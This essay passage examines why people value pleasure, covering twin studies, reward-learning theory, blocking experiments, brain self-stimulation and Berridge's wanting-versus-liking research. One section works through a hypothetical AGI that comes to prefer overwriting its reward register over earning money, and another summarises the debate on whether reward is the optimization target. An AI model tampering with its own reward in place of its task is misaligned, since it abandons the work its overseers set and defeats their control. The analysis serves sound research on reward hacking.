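If temperament explains part of the difference, genes may too. Researchers estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* (Schermer, Feather and colleagues, 2008) reports how 690 Australian twins aged 18 to 33 answered one of Schwartz's questionnaires. For hedonism, the scores of identical twins correlated at 0.23 and those of fraternal twins at 0.14.

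If families treat both kinds of twins alike, the extra similarity between identical twins comes from the other half of their genes. Doubling it therefore gives a rough estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that genes account for:

heritability = 2 × (0.23 − 0.14) = 0.18

Genes would then account for 0.18 of the identical twins' correlation of 0.23, leaving 0.05 for the family environment that twins share. The remaining 0.77 of the variation comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including separate experiences and measurement error. Schermer and colleagues used a more complex statistical model and got almost the same figures.

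The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 36%. It also depends on the brother-sister fraternal pairs, whose scores were almost unrelated (−0.03). Same-sex fraternal twins correlated at 0.33, higher than identical twins, so using them as the only fraternal pairs would give an impossible negative heritability. The study therefore doesn't establish that a taste for pleasure is inherited, and the researchers advise caution about the result for hedonism in particular.

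Genes do seem to influence values more generally. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all the published twin studies on values, found statistically significant heritability estimates between 24.5% and 85.7%. The environment that family members share generally had a weaker effect, and experiences they did not share contributed to every value. Such experiences might include a drug, a teacher or a religion that only one of two brothers encounters. These findings make it unlikely that parents simply pass on an attitude to pleasure to all their children.

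### Do hedonists feel pleasure more strongly?

Some people may put pleasure first because they feel it more intensely and reasonably give it more weight. Gloor assumed that pleasure feels much the same to hedonists and their critics. If he is wrong, the two sides may be arguing about different experiences.

*A Hedonism Hub in the Human Brain* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) gives this idea a little support. The researchers scanned the brains of 87 students and graduates who had filled in Schwartz's survey. Those who gave more weight to hedonism tended to have a larger left globus pallidus, a deep brain structure involved in movement and reward. The correlation was 0.39, and it remained significant after the researchers corrected for all 190 relationships they tested. They also found it in each half of the sample, but this is weaker evidence than finding it in a new group of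 people would be.

The size of a brain structure is only indirect evidence of how pleasure feels. Zacharopoulos and colleagues speculate that a larger globus pallidus might make people more strongly motivated, which concerns how much they want things, not how much they enjoy them. The causation could also run the other way, if years of pursuing pleasure affect the brain.

People differ in how happy they are, and part of the difference may be genetic. *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components* (Bartels, 2015) reviewed 30 studies of twins and their families, whose heritability estimates for well-being ranged from 0 to 64%. But well-being is a poor measure of the capacity for pleasure. A man who enjoys music intensely may still be unhappy because he is poor and lonely.

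Anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure and a common symptom of depression, is a better test of whether people value pleasure in proportion to how strongly they feel it. If they did, those who felt little pleasure should be less attracted to the experience machine. But in Weijers's first survey, people who had felt depressed more often were more attracted to it. He asked about feeling depressed rather than loss of enjoyment, and participants could expect the machine to restore whatever they had lost. Still, the result fits the idea that people sometimes put pleasure first because they have too little of it.

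Anhedonia can also reveal what someone cares about besides pleasure. Suppose a woman who loved her garden and her Sunday visits to her mother becomes depressed and no longer enjoys either. She lets the garden go but keeps visiting, although she gets nothing from the visits and doesn't expect to feel guilty if she stops. She seems to want her mother to have company for her mother's sake. If she stopped visiting too, her choice would be harder to interpret, because depression also takes away people's energy and interest in things they value.

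Stronger pleasure alone could not explain personal hedonism. A father who feels every pleasure twice as intensely as other people might also love his daughter twice as much. To explain why someone cares only about how their own life feels, we would need to know why their other concerns are weak or absent, or why they do not endorse them.

### Do they lack attachments?

Gloor stopped wanting to enter the experience machine after particular relationships became a larger part of his identity. His history suggests that people without such relationships might be more willing to live for pleasure.

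The surveys give little sign that people who value pleasure care less about others. In the European data, people who valued hedonism did about as much voluntary work as others. Among the Australian twins, those who rated hedonism highly also tended to rate benevolence highly, with correlations of 0.40 for women and 0.44 for men. These are raw scores, so people who rate everything as important will have raised the correlations. That probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because the women's ratings of power and benevolence were unrelated (−0.02).

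Weijers tested the idea more directly by asking people whether they agreed with eight statements about flourishing. Overall, people who were flourishing were slightly more likely to refuse the machine. When he analysed the statements together, however, those who described their relationships as supportive and rewarding were more likely to favour entering. Each extra point of agreement multiplied the odds of refusing by 0.65 in the first survey and 0.69 in the second. Leading a purposeful and meaningful life had the opposite effect, multiplying the odds by 1.55 and 1.42, although neither result quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. His warning about fishing for significant results applies to both analyses.

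If the finding about relationships is real, it may come from the way Weijers described the machine. He promised respondents enhanced versions of their favourite people, which should appeal most to those who already enjoy their friends' company. In the second survey, such people also had more to lose by staying behind, because everyone they knew had gone.

The statement is also about what a person gets from relationships, and a personal hedonist has every reason to want supportive and rewarding friendships and can have them. It doesn't measure whether someone wants good things for their friends. The nearest statement on Weijers's list, about contributing to other people's happiness, had no clear effect. A man with a warm marriage and a dozen close friends may value them all for how they make him feel, and accept the machine's copies without much regret. His neighbour may have only a difficult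 brother, whom he rarely enjoys seeing, and refuse the machine because the brother would have nobody to drive him to the hospital.

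## How does learning from reward produce wants for things other than reward?

A man who refuses the experience machine because his brother needs a lift to the hospital wants something besides his own good feelings, even if his brain learned what to want from reward. Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that we come to want whatever we had in mind when reward surprised us. Reward itself is only one of the things we might have had in mind, so on his account a mind shaped by reward generally won't end up wanting reward, or at least won't want only that.

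### How a thing comes to be wanted

Byrnes builds his account on model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward and also learns a model of the world to plan with. His imagined agent learns that a dropped ball bounces, and it learns to predict its own rewards, such as that stubbing a toe will hurt. It then does whatever looks best according to those predictions. But it can't use the mechanism that gives out reward to evaluate hypothetical situations. For example, a woman who wonders whether a film would be as good the second time can only guess until she watches it again.

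Her guess depends on the concepts in her model of the world, and wants attach to those concepts. Nobody can want a dish they have never conceived of, however much they would enjoy it. Learning a fact is also different from acquiring a want. Byrnes's later essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) gives the example of hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, which changes a person's beliefs but not their wants. Trying a new activity and finding it delightful does change their wants.

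An agent's wants change in response to reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Credit assignment determines which thoughts or actions become more wanted after an unexpected reward, and Byrnes thinks it is crude. He pictures a demon that can edit an agent's desires but doesn't understand the world, so it makes whatever the agent is thinking about then more desirable. A boy who unexpectedly scores a goal in borrowed boots may come to want the boots as well as the goal.

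Suppose a girl gives her brother half a biscuit, he laughs, and she is surprised by how good this feels. Because she is thinking about his laughter when she feels this reward, it slightly strengthens her desire for him to laugh. The next day she may look for a way to make him laugh without thinking about how she will feel.

Sober replied to Butler that a desire may itself come from an expectation of pleasure. The girl expected no pleasure when she shared the biscuit. If brains learn as Byrnes describes, some desires come from past reward without any expectation of pleasure, which is what an opponent of psychological hedonism needs to show.

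*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar process. Thoughts that predict reward become rewarding themselves, which is how people come to pursue money or collect stamps. One of its examples is a Christian who loses his faith but still believes in helping the poor. Helping was once a means to an afterlife of great well-being. Now that he no longer expects the afterlife, he may find a new justification for helping or simply call it decent.

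By the same reasoning, a want should fade when it stops bringing reward, as when depressed people lose interest in things they no longer enjoy. Concern for people far away is then puzzling, because their troubles don't affect us directly. Byrnes suggests in *Perils* that just thinking about someone's suffering can be as unpleasant as stubbing a toe. He also suggests that the brain learns to recognize other people, and so to feel compassion for them, when we meet them in person, and that this learning pauses when nobody is there. We would then keep caring about absent friends, because we wouldn't gradually learn that neglecting them does us no harm. This is a hypothesis about brain circuits, and Byrnes says he has simplified it.

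### When does reward itself get the credit?

Sometimes a person is thinking about the good feeling itself when reward arrives, and then some of the credit should go to the feeling. Byrnes therefore expects most people to have a weak wireheading drive. He lists timing, priors and a rule he calls "Finders Keepers" as influences on its strength.

If credit goes mainly to what was in mind slightly before the surprise, the thought of candy can get credit because it comes before the reward, but the good feeling comes with the reward or after it, too late to get much. According to *Contiguity and overshadowing interactions in the rapid-streaming procedure*, people and other animals in experiments respond less to a cue if a longer delay separated it from the outcome during training. But this is evidence about cues that come too early, and a feeling that comes too late may be different. Long pleasures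 are also hard to fit into this account. In a hot bath, the good feeling of the first minute comes before that of the second, so it is early enough to get credit if the second minute is better than expected.

Priors are built-in biases about which kinds of concept get credit for which kinds of outcome. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that came before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that came before illness, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suspects that brains also favour simple sights, sounds and tastes over abstract ideas, though he says he is confused about how this works. Such a bias would make people want candy rather than "certain neural signals in my brain". It would do less to stop them wanting to feel good, because a pleasant feeling is no more abstract than a taste. So it may help explain why few people long for dopamine,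 but not why most people care about things besides pleasure.

Finders Keepers means that the first good predictor of a reward keeps the credit. A child learns early that eating candy predicts a reward. Years later, she learns that signals in her brain predict the same reward just as well. By then she already expects the reward, so there is no prediction error, the signals get no credit, and knowing about them doesn't make her want them.

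### Leon Kamin's rats

Byrnes connects this rule with blocking, an effect that the psychologist Leon Kamin reported in the late 1960s. Seraganian (2022) describes the experiment in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*. Rats were pressing a bar for food. One group first had 16 trials in which a foot shock followed a noise, then eight in which a shock followed the noise and a light together. A control group had only the last eight trials. Kamin then switched on the light alone and measured how much the rats slowed their bar pressing.

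Kamin's measure, the suppression ratio, is the number of lever presses during the light divided by the total during the light and an equal period before it. A rat that stops pressing out of fear scores 0, and a rat that ignores the light scores about 0.5. The control group averaged about 0.05, and the group that had already learned that the noise predicted the shock averaged 0.45. Both groups had seen the light before a shock equally often, but the rats that already expected the shock had learned almost nothing about the light. Kamin concluded that learning requires surprise. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula based on prediction error.

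Kamin also trained other rats on the light first and found that the light could then block learning about the noise. Which cue blocked the other depended on the order of training, at least for these two cues, which rats learned about equally fast when each was presented alone.

Something similar may happen to elevator passengers. *Ears Wide Shut* reports that none of more than 1,100 participants had ever noticed that the sound of an arriving elevator indicates its direction, even though some took elevators every day. One suggested explanation is that passengers already had another cue, but they may also not have been listening.

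### Fifteen failures

Blocking became a standard test for theories of learning, but it is harder to produce than textbooks imply. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reports 15 experiments on mice and rats in Leuven and Los Angeles, none of which found a significant effect. In the last, the researchers copied a published procedure as closely as they could, registered their plan in advance and used 60 animals, which gave them a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Taken together, the results were nearly eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was. Maes and colleagues still accept that blocking is real, but they conclude that it depends heavily on the details of the procedure and suspect that journals have published too few failures to find it.

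Soto, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* (2017), replied that most of the failures were predictable. In ten of the experiments, both cues were sounds, and newer theories predict weaker blocking when cues are similar, because animals may treat them as a single event. In three others, the control animals barely responded to the test cue, so there was little learning to block. Two failures, both with mice, remain unexplained. Soto's explanation of the three experiments is persuasive, but he acknowledges that, as far as he knows, nobody had directly tested the prediction about similar cues. Seraganian adds that Maes and colleagues averaged over as many as ten test trials, during which fear or expectation fades in both groups, whereas Kamin used only the first.

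Other studies also suggest that blocking is real but easily lost. *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* (2016) found blocking in mice, but only if a visual cue kept predicting food long after the mice were fully responding to it. In one experiment in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* (2023), people judged which foods caused an allergy, and blocking made a difference of only 0.15 standard deviations. Alcalá, Ogallar and colleagues (2023), in *Further evidence for the role of temporal contiguity*, studied a related kind of competition, in which a cue has less influence when people learn about it together with another cue than when they learn about it alone. A five-second gap before the unpleasant outcome weakened this competition.

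Byrnes's rule is therefore more likely to hold when the first predictor is very familiar, the reward follows quickly, and the two predictors are easy to tell apart. "Earning money" is easy to tell apart from "a number in memory is high", but "eating candy" is harder to separate from "enjoying candy" because they nearly always happen together and feel like one experience. The credit might then go to the whole experience, and a person might want to enjoy candy without wanting either the candy or the pleasure by itself.

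### A worked example

One post in *AGI and Wireheading*, most likely by Byrnes, applies the rule to a machine. Programmers train an AGI to make money by rewarding it in proportion to its earnings. The computer stores the reward as a number at one address in memory, the reward register. Everything the AGI has experienced fits equally well with the hypothesis that it gets reward for earning money and the hypothesis that it gets reward when the number in the register is high. The difference matters once the AGI can overwrite the register.

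We can work through a small version of this with a simplified form of Rescorla and Wagner's formula. Each concept has a weight, which represents how much the AGI wants it. After every reward, the weight of each active concept changes by the same amount:

change in weight = 0.2 × (reward − summed weights of active concepts)

The part in brackets is the reward prediction error. Suppose each success at earning money gives a reward of 1. The weight of "earning money" starts at 0 and rises to 0.2 after the first reward, 0.36 after the second and 0.488 after the third. After 20 rewards it is 1 − 0.8²⁰ = 0.988, so the next reward produces almost no prediction error.

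Now the AGI learns about the reward register, and from then on it thinks "the reward register is high" whenever it earns money. Only about 0.012 of the reward is still unexpected, and the two concepts share it equally, so the new one gains at most about 0.006. The AGI knows that a high register always accompanies reward, but a plan to overwrite the register without earning anything still looks worthless to it.

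Then a fault overwrites the register and produces a reward of 10. The active concepts are "overwriting the register", with a weight of 0, and "the reward register is high", with a weight of 0.006. The prediction error is 9.994, so each weight rises by about 2.0. How good a plan looks is the sum of the weights of the concepts it involves.

| | Earning money | Register is high | Overwriting the register | Plan to earn | Plan to overwrite |
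|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After 20 rewards** | 0.988 | 0 | 0 | 0.988 | 0 |
| **After the AGI learns about the register** | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.006 |
| **After one accidental overwrite** | 0.994 | 2.005 | 1.999 | 2.999 | 4.003 |
| **After earning money once more** | 0.594 | 1.605 | 1.999 | 2.199 | 3.604 |

After the accident, the AGI rates both plans higher because both involve a high register, but it now rates overwriting highest. The last row shows what happens if the AGI earns money once more anyway. It expects a reward of 3.0 and gets 1, so "earning money" loses 0.4 of its weight, even though the work brings the same reward as before.

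Unless an accident changed the register, the AGI would have to decide to overwrite it before it had any wish to. It would have a reason not to if it foresaw that it would stop earning money afterwards. But the post notes that the AGI might change the number by mistake, experiment out of curiosity or misunderstand what would follow, or that a cosmic ray might flip a bit.

The first predictor keeps the credit only if it predicts reward well, and in the example "earning money" predicts it perfectly. Suppose instead that sales give a reward of 0.5 or 1.5 at random, and that the register counts as high only after the better ones. The errors then continue until "earning money" has a weight of 0.5 and "the reward register is high" has a weight of 1.0. Overwriting the register now has a higher predicted reward than a poor sale, even though nothing has ever tampered with the register.

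### Why reading about cocaine doesn't addict

A woman who has only read about cocaine is in much the same position as the AGI before the accident. She may know which molecules the drug binds to and believe it would feel extraordinary. But reading doesn't deliver the reward that taking cocaine would, so there is no large prediction error and the thought "I am going to take cocaine" gains very little weight.

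The forum post gives this explanation for people who have never tried wireheading. It places the learning in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. It calls them "stupid" because they store which patterns of activity in the cortex came before reward without understanding what the patterns mean. The pattern for "I am going to wirehead now" has no history of reward until someone tries wireheading, when a single try links it to a very large reward.

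Reading about cocaine may still make it somewhat attractive, because a plan to take it includes the thought "I am going to feel really good," a familiar thought that has often come before reward. The post describes this attraction as weaker and more indirect, and says that worry about neglecting one's family can outweigh it.

Experience can create a want quickly. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes says one delicious meal is enough to make him book another table and work out which bus to take around the roadworks. He thinks that a few presses of a button that gives an AGI reward would likewise make it want more presses, but that telling it about the button would not.

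Someone who understands this can avoid the first try. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to get addicted. He judges the plan to smoke by the wants he has now, not by those he would have after a year of smoking. In *Perils*, he imagines a man who has spent years on a disarmament project and hears about a meditation workshop that would leave him perfectly content with the world as it is. The man declines to go, because he wants the project to succeed and the workshop would make him stop trying.

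### Why the order matters

If present wants decide which new pleasures a person tries, and those pleasures then change the wants, two people with similar brains could end up wanting very different things. The forum post imagines parents who would be horrified to neglect their family for a wire in the brain, and people addicted to the wire who might be just as horrified to give it up for a family. This is only an illustration, but the same thing happens in the worked example. If the AGI had known only about the register during the first 20 rewards, the register would have ended up with the 0.994 and "earning money" with the 0.006. Overwriting the register would then have looked almost as good as earning money, and any saving in effort could have led the AGI to choose it.

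The post concludes that programmers can't give a "baby" AGI easy access to its own reward, because it would try its reward register at once and soon want nothing else. They might do better to wait until the AGI is intelligent and understands itself, because by then it would want other things and could foresee losing them. The post says only "maybe, maybe not" about whether such an AGI would wirehead, but a later post in the thread suggests that late access is probably both necessary and sufficient to avoid wireheading with reasonably high probability. "Sufficient" seems too strong, since one accident or an imperfect first predictor could undo the advantage of waiting.

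Byrnes's candy example has a single source of reward, but people enjoy many things, and a good feeling accompanies all of them. Suppose a child enjoys ten activities equally often, each with a reward of 1, and notices the good feeling every time from the start. The feeling gains credit every time, while each activity gains credit only one time in ten. By the rule above, the weights settle at about 0.91 for feeling good and 0.09 for each activity, so the child is close to being a personal hedonist. But if she starts noticing the feeling only after 20 rewards for each activity have taught her to want it, the weight for feeling good settles at about 0.01.

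Real children are presumably somewhere in between, and timing should reduce the feeling's share. Still, the calculation suggests one way people might come to differ. A boy who pays close attention to his own feelings from an early age, or who moves between so many homes that little else stays the same, might learn to care more about feeling good than his brother does. This would fit the twin studies, in which experiences that siblings do not share help explain their values, but so would many other explanations involving childhood.

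### Can an agent reason its way to wanting reward?

An agent that plans well may come to want a wireheading machine without first using one by accident. Herd and colleagues point out that people value very abstract ideas, including "doing rewarding new things". Someone who has never seen such a machine has still discovered many new pleasures, most of them worth trying, so the idea of a machine that provides an easy new pleasure already appeals to her. In terms of the worked example, "a new source of pleasure" already has a good deal of weight, even if "using this machine" has none.

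An AGI could also learn to want this without experiencing the reward. Byrnes himself says that an agent can imagine carrying out a plan, notice that its wants and its predictions of reward disagree, and change one to match the other. Suppose the AGI imagines overwriting the register and predicts a reward of 10. If it learns from the imagined reward as it would from a real one, the arithmetic is the same as after the accident, and the plan to overwrite rises to 4.0.

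It might not predict a reward of 10. It learned to predict reward from occasions when it was earning money, so its predictions might depend on earning money too. Its knowledge about the register is a fact about a computer, like the fact about Kampala, and some process would have to turn that fact into a prediction of reward. According to the post, there is no obvious mechanism for this. But a mind clever enough to find the register could probably also work out what a high number there would do, and it would be risky to assume that this conclusion never affects its wants.

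A reader's comment on *Perils* suggests that reasoning can change what people want. Few people before the eighteenth century had anything like a utilitarian's concern for everyone's welfare, and some people now feel it strongly. The commenter thinks they came to value it by reasoning about it or by meeting the idea often enough. If argument can make people care about the welfare of strangers, it might also make them care only about their own pleasure. That may be harder, because the argument would have to remove concerns they already have. People who come to care about distant strangers usually already care about somebody nearby, and the argument extends that concern.

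AI researchers disagree about how far this objection reaches. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training an agent with reward does not in general make it pursue reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of planning with a model of the world, so the essay can't settle what a planner would do. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern maintains that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

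Byrnes answers that a planner still has to judge each plan by the wants it has at the time. It may correctly predict that tampering would bring enormous reward and leave it wanting nothing else, and treat the loss of its other wants as a reason not to tamper. Any wish for reward it acquired through reasoning would be one want among several. This is a good reply to the claim that such an agent must wirehead, and it fits people who are curious about heroin but never try it. It doesn't show that the other wants will always be stronger than the wish for reward.

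He has also become more worried about learning that continues for a long time. In *Perils*, he argues that updates push an agent's desires ever closer to whatever it actually gets reward for, including loopholes. An agent can resist by avoiding certain experiences, as he does with cigarettes, and programmers could stop some of the updates. But then the agent's final desires depend on what it happened to want when the updates stopped, which makes them hard to predict.

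### What evidence would decide

Researchers could test the disagreement on a planning agent that had learned to want something specific, such as delivering parcels in a simulated town. They would teach it that overwriting a register brings far more reward than any delivery, without letting it try this. They could then score the result using the definition in Turner's essay, which says a reward optimizer gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward.

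Byrnes's account predicts that the agent would mostly keep delivering parcels until something overwrote the register once, and would then want to overwrite it again. If agents began overwriting it without that experience, and better planners did so more often, his critics would be right about planners of that kind. Researchers would have to vary whether the agent learned about the register early or late, and whether it updated its wants from imagined rewards. An agent built to rank imagined futures only by predicted reward pursues reward by design, so its behavior would reveal little about brains.

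With people, researchers could compare how much someone wants an unfamiliar pleasure after an accurate description with how much they want it after trying it once. A large increase after the try would support Byrnes, particularly if people had already predicted correctly how good it would feel. Blocking experiments that used a feeling as the second cue, instead of a light or a tone, might show whether wanting an activity first keeps a person from coming to want the feeling that goes with it.

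## What happens when intense pleasure becomes directly available?

Byrnes predicts that hearing about a pleasure changes what a person wants very little, but trying it once can change it a lot. The most extreme tests of this prediction come from animals and people who could trigger reward in their own brains.

Rats were the first to get direct access to intense pleasure. James Olds, an American psychologist, put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open enclosure and pressed a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. He and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats deliver the current themselves by pressing a lever, and published the results as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of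 septal area and other regions* (1954). A Macmillan textbook reports that some of Olds's rats pressed the lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour.

The effect depended on where the electrode was. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes in different places, rats worked for the current at 36 and avoided it at 11, and the other 29 had no effect on motivation.

Olds wrote in 1956 that a hungry rat often ignored food to stimulate itself. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day to earn all their food by pressing a lever. They then added a second lever that delivered brain stimulation during the same hour. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour pressing the second lever that they would have starved.

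### Robert Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes into people's brains in 1950. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) reports that the work lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients.

The best known is a 24-year-old man whom Heath called B-19. *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, in Scientific American, describes how Heath gave him a device with buttons that stimulated different parts of his brain. B-19 stimulated his septal region, an area that Heath associated with pleasure, 1,200 times in one session, 1,500 in another and 900 in a third. The 1,500 presses took three hours, or about seven seconds each, a tenth of the rate of the fastest rats. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and protested whenever someone took the device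 away.

Heath wanted to make B-19 heterosexual. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, and he had told Heath that he thought about suicide every day, so it is doubtful that he could consent freely. Heath hired a prostitute to have sex with B-19 in the laboratory while the electrodes recorded his brain activity.

Other patients fared worse. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, two patients in Heath's first study of people with schizophrenia died of brain abscesses after the operation, and others had seizures and infections. A seventeen-year-old girl spent two days in a coma, and Heath counted her as his best clinical result. Later, he and his colleagues gave LSD and mescaline to patients with electrodes in their brains to observe psychosis, without expecting the drugs to help them. In a 1963 experiment, his group put electrodes into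 eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain and kept changing which electrodes his lever and button activated. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* uses this as a clear example of mind control.

Heath's results are also scientifically unreliable. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused him of working without proper controls and reading what he wanted into the data. Heath's claims about what patients felt need particular caution because he hoped to show that he could produce pleasure.

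In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath himself concluded from two patients that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure, so frequent pressing does not prove that the stimulation is pleasant. One of the patients often chose a button that made him irritable, because it seemed to bring him close to recovering a memory he could not quite grasp.

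### The woman with the dial

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a later case that did not involve Heath. To treat a 48-year-old woman's chronic pain, doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensation. She could adjust the current with a dial, and she soon discovered that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations, though not orgasm.

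Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes a case report on a woman who could stimulate her own brain through an implant. She kept the current at three quarters of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength. At her worst, she did this all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to make it stronger. She carried on despite episodes of rapid heartbeat, and the stimulation weakened the left side of her body. At times she begged for less access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. In the last two years the report covers, she had frequent attacks of anxiety and did almost nothing apart from using the stimulator.

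Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. One case can't show how often this happens, and doctors are more likely to write up a patient who injures her finger by overusing the dial than one who uses it as instructed. But we can learn more from her case than from B-19's about what direct access can do to a life, because she had the stimulator at home for years and could have spent the time with her family.

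She also resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. When she asked for less access, she was trying to keep herself from acting on a desire she knew would return. Her demands to have the device back show how strong the desire was, but not that she thought using it was the best way to live.

### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has argued for decades that she and the rats may have kept pressing for some reason other than pleasure. He separates *liking*, the pleasure of a reward, from *wanting*, the pull that makes an animal go after it. Wanting in this narrower sense, which he calls incentive salience, is an urge that comes in bursts, usually when a person meets a reminder of the reward. It can differ from what the person plans or thinks best.

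Berridge measures liking in animals that can't describe their feelings by their facial expressions. Human babies relax and lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and gape when they taste something bitter. Rats do much the same. He measures wanting by how hard an animal works for a reward or how much of it the animal consumes.

When Berridge began his research, most neuroscientists thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they thought so too, and expected rats without dopamine to stop enjoying sugar. In one experiment, researchers destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the parts of the rats' brains most involved in reward. The rats stopped eating, drinking and pursuing other rewards, but they licked their lips as much as ever when the researchers put a sweet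 solution into their mouths.

*Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) reviews other experiments that separate the two. Some involve the nucleus accumbens, which receives much of the brain's dopamine. In rats, it contains a "hotspot" of about one cubic millimetre where opioid drugs at least double the signs of liking.

| What researchers did to rats | Wanting | Liking |
|---|---|---|
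| Destroyed nearly all the dopamine | Disappeared | Normal |
| Stimulated the hypothalamus electrically | Rats ate at least four times as much | No increase, and some signs of disgust |
| Put an opioid drug into the hotspot | Increased | At least doubled |
| Stimulated dopamine in the same hotspot | Increased | No change |

The second row is the most relevant to Olds's rats, because their electrodes were often in the hypothalamus or along the same pathway. If the current had made food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more. Instead they ate ravenously while sometimes gaping at pure sugar as though it were bitter.

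When experimenters switched on a rewarding electrode without the rat pressing anything, the rat would often suddenly eat, drink, mate or look after pups. This was puzzling because many psychologists of the time thought that reward came from satisfying a need, so an electrode that made a rat hungrier should have been a punishment. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge argues that the current made whatever was nearby more attractive, including the lever when nothing else was there.

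Evidence from people also supports this, though much of it is self-reported. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want cocaine, but not how much they say they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, still give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes.

Some neuroscientists think that wanting and enjoyment separate less often in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally follows how rewarding something is, and that the exceptions often come from artificial interference with dopamine, including by drugs. This is a good reason not to assume that people seldom enjoy what they want, but it matters less for wires in the brain and cocaine, which interfere artificially.

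### Did the patients feel pleasure?

Berridge and Kringelbach searched the published cases for evidence that brain electrodes had given anyone great pleasure, and found little. Heath never quoted B-19 as saying that the current felt good, or described him as exclaiming with delight. Stimulation also made B-19 want sex more, rather than replacing it.

More recent patients have sounded even less ecstatic. When doctors in Cologne switched on an electrode in one man's nucleus accumbens, he noticed no change, but said he had never visited the city's cathedral and would like to. He went the next day. A woman with the same kind of implant said she wanted to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed twelve years earlier. These patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on.

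Berridge and Kringelbach may be too quick to dismiss B-19's pleasure. Heath wrote that the patient reported it, and the lack of a direct quotation is weak evidence that he felt none. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that some electrodes may produce pleasure and that others clearly relieve pain or distress. The thalamic patient probably enjoyed the stimulation at first, since her sensations were erotic and her doctors called her response pleasurable. But the pleasure doesn't seem large enough to explain why she kept stimulating herself until she had an ulcer.

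The New York Review of Books describes a 2012 case from Germany in which the patient's happiness is harder to doubt. Doctors adjusted an electrode in the nucleus accumbens of a young man with obsessive-compulsive disorder. At one volt he was sad and anxious. At four he had no anxiety and rated his happiness ten out of ten, and at five he was so euphoric that he felt he was losing control. He asked for four volts, but his doctors insisted on three, which left him "relatively happy". He did not ask for the strongest feeling available, perhaps because losing control was unpleasant, or perhaps because he wanted to stay in control for its own sake.

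Cocaine raises a difficulty for Berridge because it increases dopamine and people who take it usually say that it feels wonderful. He and Kringelbach suggest that cocaine also releases the brain's own opioids, which do produce pleasure, and that intense wanting can be mistaken for pleasure because it makes everything seem attractive and exciting. If so, introspection is less reliable than Sinhababu's argument for hedonism requires. A hedonist could reply that excitement is pleasant if it seems pleasant to the person having it, and observing rats' facial expressions can't settle that disagreement.

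### Can we want what we have never enjoyed?

*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a post on an online forum, uses these findings against psychological hedonism. It argues that if the brain has separate systems for wanting and liking, then we do not want only pleasure. That does not follow, because wanting could have its own circuits and still always aim at pleasure.

A salt experiment, which the post also mentions, is more telling. Berridge's 2018 article describes rats that learned they would get a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea whenever a metal lever came through the wall. They hated it and soon shrank from the lever. Researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies lose sodium, which had never happened to them before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it before tasting the salt again. All their memories of that taste were bad, so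 they could not have learned to expect pleasure from it.

This result doesn't fit the simplest version of learning from reward either, since the lever had never come before anything good. Animals seem to have built-in ways of wanting a few things their bodies need, including salt. Someone who has never tried cocaine has no built-in need for it, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that reading about the drug will create a craving.

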